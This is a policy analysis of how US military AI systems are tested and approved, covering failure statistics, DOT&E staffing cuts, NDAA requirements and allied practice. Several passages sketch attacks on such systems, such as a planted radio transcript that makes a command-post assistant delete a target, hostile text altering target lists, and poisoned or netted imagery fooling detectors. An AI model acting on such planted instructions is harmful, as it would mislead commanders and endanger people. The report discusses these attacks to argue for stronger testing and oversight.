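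Proof can reduce the testing further. If engineers prove that a program works for 99.9 per cent of the inputs it will normally receive, they need to test only the remaining 0.1 per cent. The failure rate on those inputs can be as high as one in a million, and showing that it is no higher takes about three million clean runs instead of three billion. But an enemy would choose inputs from the unproven part, where the program could fail as often as once in a million runs rather than once in a billion.

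Multiplying small probabilities is the method that transfers worst to war, because an intruder who controls the update server can disable both computers at once. A trained detector also has no line of code for "recognise a truck" that an engineer could trace to a requirement, and it changes quickly. Sofia and colleagues contrast defence hardware, which armies buy on a timescale of decades, with AI models that may need updates within hours. An airliner's design, by contrast, changes slowly enough for evidence from millions of flights to build up.

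Aviation's design methods transfer better. Engineers can keep the rules for releasing a weapon in a small, separate program, as in the drone's assurance case, so that a detector error is not enough to cause an attack. Armed forces can also ground a fleet, as aviation regulators do. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second. In both crashes, a flight-control function acted on false readings from a single sensor. The aircraft had passed certification, and the whole fleet shared the same design.

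### The comparison with people

Commanders have never had proof that a weapon is safe. They use missiles that sometimes miss and rely on analysts who get tired, and they accept the risk when the alternative looks worse. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons likewise requires "sufficient confidence", not proof.

Stanley told Congress that before Maven, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. He said advanced AI can sift large amounts of data faster and "often more accurately, than any analyst alone". After the campaign against Iran, he saw the remaining question as how to extend the technology to more than three million users, rather than whether it works.

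Delaying deployment for more testing can also do harm. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks". Suppose analysts miss 10 of every 100 missile launchers and a model would miss 4. If 100 launchers appear each month, each month of further testing leaves six more launchers undetected. Some precautions designed for crewed aircraft may also be unnecessary. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends adapting test-safety rules because uncrewed systems pose different risks to human life. That argument is persuasive for a drone that might crash on a test range, but less so for one that might target the wrong building.

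This reply is right about ordinary errors, if somebody has measured them. Stanley's statement gives no error rates for analysts or for Maven. Measuring them would not be expensive. If the true miss rates are 10 and 4 per cent, a trial with about 220 targets for each side would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level. Both sides would need the same video and time pressure, and some targets should be under nets. CNAS adds that technical scores may not track operational performance, so the trial should also compare whole teams on a mission, with and without the software.

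Comparing systems on rare harms takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they kill no more often than American drivers. No army can test for mistaken strikes on that scale, and wartime data comes only after the harm has occurred.

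### When every copy fails at once

An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen together. Suppose that each day 100 analysts each look for one of 100 trucks, and each independently misses it 10 per cent of the time. Together they will miss about ten trucks a day and hardly ever more than 20. Now suppose copies of one model look for all 100 trucks instead. On 98 days out of 100 they miss two trucks, but on the other two days the enemy uses a pattern that defeats every copy, and they miss all 100. The model's average is about four missed trucks a day, less than half the analysts' figure. A commander might still prefer the analysts, especially as the enemy could save the pattern for the day of an offensive.

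Adding more drones with the same model does little to help. Nuclear engineers describe the problem with a factor β, the share of failures that come from a cause common to every copy. If one drone fails with probability p, the chance that two both fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If each drone has a 4 per cent chance (p) of missing a truck and failures are fully independent, two drones both miss it 0.16 per cent of the time. If half of the failures have a common cause (β = 0.5), both drones miss it about 2 per cent of the time, and the rate stays at about 2 per cent however many drones the unit adds. A test of one drone can measure p but not β.

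Richard and colleagues make the same point about fleets built on one or two language models, which can fail together for the same reason. Maven has this kind of concentration. Harper quotes a senior official saying that its user count roughly doubled between January and September 2026, and Stanley describes it as a single view for everyone from forward-deployed operators to the president. If a shared component makes an error, a senior officer who checks a junior officer's work on the same screen may see the same error.

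People can also fail together. The outdated record of the school in Minab could have misled many careful planners, because they would all have been relying on the same agency. Shared software is also easier to correct once a flaw is found, since one update can fix every copy, while retraining thousands of analysts takes much longer. The comparison with people therefore depends on how independent the old checks were and how quickly an update can reach the field.

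Buying from several suppliers, as Richard and colleagues suggest, should reduce shared failures, but two models trained on the same pictures may fail on the same cases. Testers can check by giving the second model the cases the first missed. If each model misses 4 per cent of trucks and their failures are independent, the second should also miss about 4 per cent of those cases. If it misses 60 per cent, the army is paying for a second model that adds little protection. In that case, a few analysts who search plain video and check original reports may be a better backup, provided they practise often enough to take over when the software fails.

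## Why military assurance lags behind fielding

Before a US military AI system goes into use, several officials each have to accept part of its risk. All of them can do their jobs properly without anyone checking the risk of an attack on the AI itself.

### Who has to approve a system

A system that connects to a military network needs a security authorisation, which the Pentagon calls an authority to operate. An authorising official reviews evidence about accounts, encryption, logs and known software flaws, then signs to accept the remaining risk, sometimes with conditions. Gabriele Chiulli, who wrote the Army's 2025 warning about its new command network, was an authorising official.

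Each service's test agency runs operational tests. DOT&E approves the test plans and reports independently to the defence secretary and Congress, but only for programmes on its oversight list. By law, a major weapon programme cannot move to full production until it has completed operational testing.

Weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator also need a senior review under Directive 3000.09. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally approve such a weapon before formal development (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). A similar panel decides again before anyone uses it. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, and Congress must then receive an unclassified notice within 30 days.

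| Who decides | What they judge | An attack they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising official | Whether the software and network are secure enough to use | Netting that hides a truck from the detector |
| Operational testers | Whether a unit can do its mission with the system | A planted report that works only on the model that replaced the tested one |
| Reviewers under Directive 3000.09 | Whether people keep enough judgement over a weapon that can pick its own targets | Hostile text that changes a list of proposed targets |

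The authorising official can confirm that the server is patched and that the officer's account may edit the target list, but both remain true when the radio transcript makes the command-post assistant delete a target. The assistant doesn't fire anything, so the directive's reviewers may never see it.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring much of this software under the directive, but it would also give the same few senior officials far more to review.

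The example drone might also avoid the senior review because it attacks only targets that its operator has confirmed, which makes it semi-autonomous. The directive still requires testing against adversaries who adapt, but no senior panel has to examine the results. Correct classification is therefore important, but Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse the categories.

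### The orders to move faster

On January 9, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). It requires officials to remove "blockers" in areas including security authorisation, testing and certification. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, must arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, and the ability to meet this deadline becomes a primary criterion for buying a supplier's models.

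The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in law. This includes operational tests required only by a department manual, but not those required by Congress. Much of the Pentagon's guidance on testing AI appears only in such manuals.

CDAO must measure how quickly the main projects deploy and must rank many others by "speed and impact". The strategy's public text sets no comparable measure for how well a system withstands attack. A manager who spends six weeks on a red-team test will therefore look slower in the monthly report and get no credit for what the team finds.

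President Trump followed on June 5 with a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to adoption. The memorandum calls for the most advanced models to be available "without delay", but it also orders substantial work on assurance.

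Hegseth had 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. By October 3, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to submit standard methods for testing AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks. A plan for more computing power was also to include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. As of early December, no updated directive appears to be public. The test methods have not been published either, but this is weaker evidence of delay because the agencies may keep them classified.

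### The case for speed

Supporters of faster fielding mainly argue that the approval process does not account for the harm caused by waiting. Hegseth said in a November 2025 speech that the Pentagon wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). Acquisition risk here is the chance of buying something flawed, and operational risk is the chance that troops have to fight without something they need. The January strategy applies the same reasoning to AI, and holds that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

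They also expect to learn more from use than from planning. The strategy calls for giving tools to operators, collecting their feedback within days and sending out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Ukraine's drone makers work in much the same way. No test office could have predicted all the jammers and nets their drones have faced.

Rapid replacement can also make an enemy's research obsolete. Suppose an enemy needs 45 days with a captured drone to find a netting pattern that defeats its detector. If the army replaces the detector every 90 days, the pattern works half the time. If the army replaces it every 30 days, the detector is gone before the enemy finds the pattern. This helps only if the old pattern fails against each new detector, but it often still works because models trained on similar pictures tend to share weaknesses.

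The best argument for the 30-day target is that newer models are often safer. Anthropic's leading model, for example, became much harder to hijack between February and September 2026. A headquarters that kept the February model while testers evaluated its successor would have been much easier to attack.

However, learning in use depends on people noticing failures. A pilot notices when jamming cuts the video and can tell the maker that evening. But if an officer's AI assistant deletes a target and then correctly answers a question about a bridge, the officer sees no failure to report. Similarly, if a detector ignores trucks with striped roofs, its screen looks the same as it would if the road were empty. Field experience therefore reveals problems caused by jamming, heat and bad weather much more reliably than those caused by poisoned data or planted instructions.

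### The critics' case

Kane and Chaudhry agree with the supporters that many of the old barriers were worth removing, but they object that the Pentagon has removed them without building the staff, policies and equipment to evaluate the systems it now lets in. NSPM-11 makes assurance one of its four pillars, but they point out that it names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. On May 1 the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier models on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate the models.

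They also argue that rushing can slow adoption. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators will discover its failures themselves, stop trusting it and work around it. They add that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its main AI projects and had said nothing about the projects' status by August.

They attribute the one-month deadline for new models to both NSPM-11 and Hegseth's January strategy, but the memorandum sets no such deadline. Hegseth can therefore change the deadline without going to the president.

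Testing takes less time when testers join a project early. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's test policies, including bringing testers into acquisition planning and testing in repeated short rounds. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to a letter from members of both armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the Pentagon had carried out none of the recommendations by August 12, 2026.

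The two sides could compromise by tying a model's permissions to the testing it has undergone. A new model could start answering questions within 30 days, once testers had run automated attacks prepared in advance. It would get permission to edit target lists only after a red team had attacked it. Troops would get the better model quickly but wait a few weeks longer to use its most dangerous tool calls.

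### The cuts at DOT&E

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 30, 2026) found that the office's authorised civilian positions then fell from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the 126 had been filled. By January 2026 the number of positions had risen to 45.

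The office also removed about 90 programmes from its oversight list. GAO's table shows 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, a drop of 92. Breaking Defense reported that the list had 173 programmes in May 2025 and then lost 90, but on GAO's figures 173 is the number that remained after the cut.

Some of these removals were routine. Military Times reports that some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight. But the list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes for four years, so a 35 per cent drop in one year is hard to explain by routine turnover alone.

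The remaining staff still have more to do. DOT&E had about 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian position before the cuts and 3.8 after the partial recovery. Those figures include administrative staff and leave out military staff, so they are only a rough guide to workload. Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know, such as electronic warfare. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and staff lost secure rooms they needed for classified work.

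The staff cuts at DOT&E have had a mixed effect on AI. The team for assessing cyber defences fell from ten positions to five, then recovered to nine, while the land warfare team fell from 19 to four and had only five by January. But the office also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which would naturally cover AI.

Hegseth defended the cuts by saying that an internal review had found duplicated work that slowed fielding, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes, but the lawmakers who wrote in August said the department had still not given Congress an analysis to justify them. DOT&E has also found services fielding systems before any operational test, a problem that an independent office is meant to catch.

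GAO reported a higher risk of "undocumented" shortfalls but no confirmed case in which a flawed weapon had reached troops because of the cuts. The lack of a confirmed case limits the finding, but it is only mildly reassuring because a flaw that nobody has documented will not appear in an audit.

The larger gap for AI may be in programmes that were never on DOT&E's oversight list. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition is a faster route for prototyping and fielding, and DOT&E's legal mandate does not explicitly cover it. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programmes. Some action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to add the middle tier to the office's mandate.

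### What Congress ordered, and what has appeared

Congress tried to close some of these gaps in its annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which took effect on December 18, 2025.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress ordered a department-wide security policy for AI. The policy must cover malicious model files, tampering, leaks, prompt injection, model theft, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing and monitoring. These requirements directly address the planted report, which a conventional security review can miss. The named threats do not include a painted truck or a patterned net, so the policy could meet the wording of the law without protecting the drone's camera against them.

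*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for the companies that build, store or host the Pentagon's AI. The framework must cover data poisoning, insider threats, tampering and theft of model weights, with the strictest rules for the most capable systems. The Pentagon must then write the rules into contracts. Congress also told it to weigh the rules' benefits against how much they would slow AI down, so the Pentagon still has considerable room to follow the priorities of the January strategy.

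*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team led by CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, and requires the Pentagon to use it on every major AI system. A major system has at least 500 users a year and could cause serious harm if compromised. Maven easily meets the user threshold, but a targeting tool with 40 users would not, even if its mistakes were just as deadly.

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline | Public result by early December 2026 |
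|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt an AI security policy | June 16, 2026 | None apparent |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practice and gaps | August 31, 2026 | None apparent |
| 1513 | Write a security framework for AI contractors | None set | None apparent |
| 1513 | Update Congress on progress | June 16, 2026 | None apparent |
| 1533 | Set up the assessment team | June 1, 2026 | None apparent |
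| 1533 | Finish the assessment framework | June 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | January 1, 2028 | Not yet due |

The Pentagon may have met its deadlines despite the empty column, because the reports go to congressional committees and the law does not require the department to publish them. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether a policy is in place and working or still unfinished.

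Fielding is on a faster schedule than assurance. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a planned headquarters for the military's drones is to reach its first working capability by October 1, 2027. That is four months after the assessment framework is due and three months before the Pentagon has to finish using it. At one new model a month, a system could go through about 18 models between the team's June 2026 deadline and the end of 2027.

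According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1507 of the same law stops the Pentagon from eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests unless it first certifies specified facts to Congress. Section 1521 sets time limits for security authorisations of cloud software. Both provisions are sensible, though the time limits help only if the authorising officials have enough staff to review the software properly in the time allowed.

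### The proposal to report AI incidents

The Pentagon may soon have to collect reports of AI failures. A House Armed Services subcommittee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act lists an "AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program" in its contents, and also has a section on deploying AI models rapidly. In July, Basumallik and colleagues found provisions on incident reporting in both the House and Senate versions. The House passed its version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Congress had still not finished the act in early December, so the Pentagon had no duty under it to run such a programme.

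Pooling reports would make rare faults much easier to find. Suppose a detector fails in a particular way once in 1,000 missions, and each unit flies 20 missions a month. A single unit would see the fault about once in four years and might blame the weather, while a hundred units pooling their reports would see it about twice a month. The reports would need to include the model version and the conditions, or analysts could not connect reports of the same fault.

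Incident reports, like learning in use, miss failures that nobody notices. The programme would work better if units also saved a sample of inputs and outputs from ordinary missions for testers to search later. Units would have to store that sample securely, since it would show an enemy where the system fails.

### Closed models, secret results and scarce testers

More money for testing would not by itself give testers access to the models. A company may let the military use its closed language model without handing over the weights or explaining every filter around it. For example, a tester who didn't know that Anthropic's system passes flagged requests to an older model could spend weeks attacking the wrong model.

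The Pentagon's recent policy deals mainly with who controls the model's use. After the dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude, NSPM-11 directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that troops depend on. The January strategy requires contracts to permit "any lawful use". The rule on disabling systems also has a security benefit, because an intruder at the company could misuse a remote off switch. But a supplier could accept all these terms and still refuse testers access to its weights.

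Companies reasonably object to sharing weights, because each extra copy is another that could be stolen. Testers could instead work on the supplier's secure computers, with a contractual right to run white-box attacks, see the filters and learn of changes in advance. The government would also need the right to give the results to the units that use the model.

Secrecy is a separate problem, because even good test results may not reach the people who need them. According to the lawmakers' letter, all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026. The law requires an unclassified version of each report. The lawmakers oppose the cuts at DOT&E, but their claim that the reports were removed is a simple factual one, and they asked the Pentagon for an explanation by August 26.

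The Pentagon has good reason to hide some results. An enemy who read that a drone misses trucks under one type of netting would know which netting to buy. That doesn't justify withholding reports that officials had already cleared for publication. DOT&E could also publish, without describing any weakness, whether testers attacked a system's AI, how much access they had and which version they tested. Congress could then see which systems testers had never attacked.

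Testers would still be scarce even if models were open and results were published. Building a working attack on a military detector takes someone who understands machine learning, sensors and network intrusion, and that person usually needs a security clearance. AI companies compete for the same people, and DOT&E lost most of its civilian posts in a few months. NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers and to begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts. These steps could help, but they could take a few years to do so.

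Automated attacks can cover part of the shortage, especially for routine checks of new versions, but they miss some of what skilled people find, as the prompt-injection experiments showed. Testers also have to judge how an attack would affect a mission. A scanner can detect that an assistant entered the wrong coordinates, but somebody who knows the unit's routine has to judge whether an officer would have caught the error.

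### Britain, NATO and China

Britain relies more on making named people responsible for the risk. The Ministry of Defence's policy JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI throughout the armed forces and the ministry, from office software to weapons. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams assess risks throughout a system's life, and more serious risks need approval from more senior people.

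The policy builds on an older British practice, the safety case, in which a project argues from evidence that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The safety case is similar to the assurance case for the example drone. One argument has to cover the whole system, so an attack is less likely to be missed because no reviewer was responsible for it. But the method depends on the project team thinking of the attack, and a team under pressure to deliver has a reason not to search thoroughly. Britain has no close equivalent of DOT&E's public annual report, so outsiders can read the policy but can seldom check how well projects follow it.

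NATO has common AI principles but leaves most approvals to its members, who each decide whether their own weapons are fit for use. Its 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, commits allies to AI that is lawful, accountable, traceable, reliable and governable, and that limits unwanted bias. The revised version also calls for a shared testing and evaluation network.

NATO can also buy quickly. In April 2025 it announced that it had acquired a version of Maven for its operational headquarters, about six months after setting out the requirement. Using the same software as the United States makes it easier for the allies to fight alongside American forces, but one flaw could then affect both. The allies would gain most from a common test programme if American testers could share their findings, but secrecy rules may prevent that.

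Much less is public about China. In a 2021 position paper for UN talks on weapons, the Chinese government called for human control over military AI and warned against seeking absolute military advantage through it. China has not published anything comparable to DOT&E's test results, so it is unclear how this position affects weapons approvals.

Chinese military writing offers some indirect evidence. Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). In them, Chinese experts worried about poor data, weak testing, vulnerable networks and whether commanders could trust AI. American testers describe largely the same problems. The articles are a few years old, though, and experts who want funding may stress weaknesses.

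This uncertainty weakens the argument that the United States should field military AI quickly because its competitors do. NSPM-11 says that these competitors are deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight, but it gives no evidence about how well their systems work or how much testing they do. If China is fielding systems that are easy to deceive, copying its pace would give the United States the same weakness. If China is instead testing carefully and still fielding quickly, the United States would need more testers to keep up.
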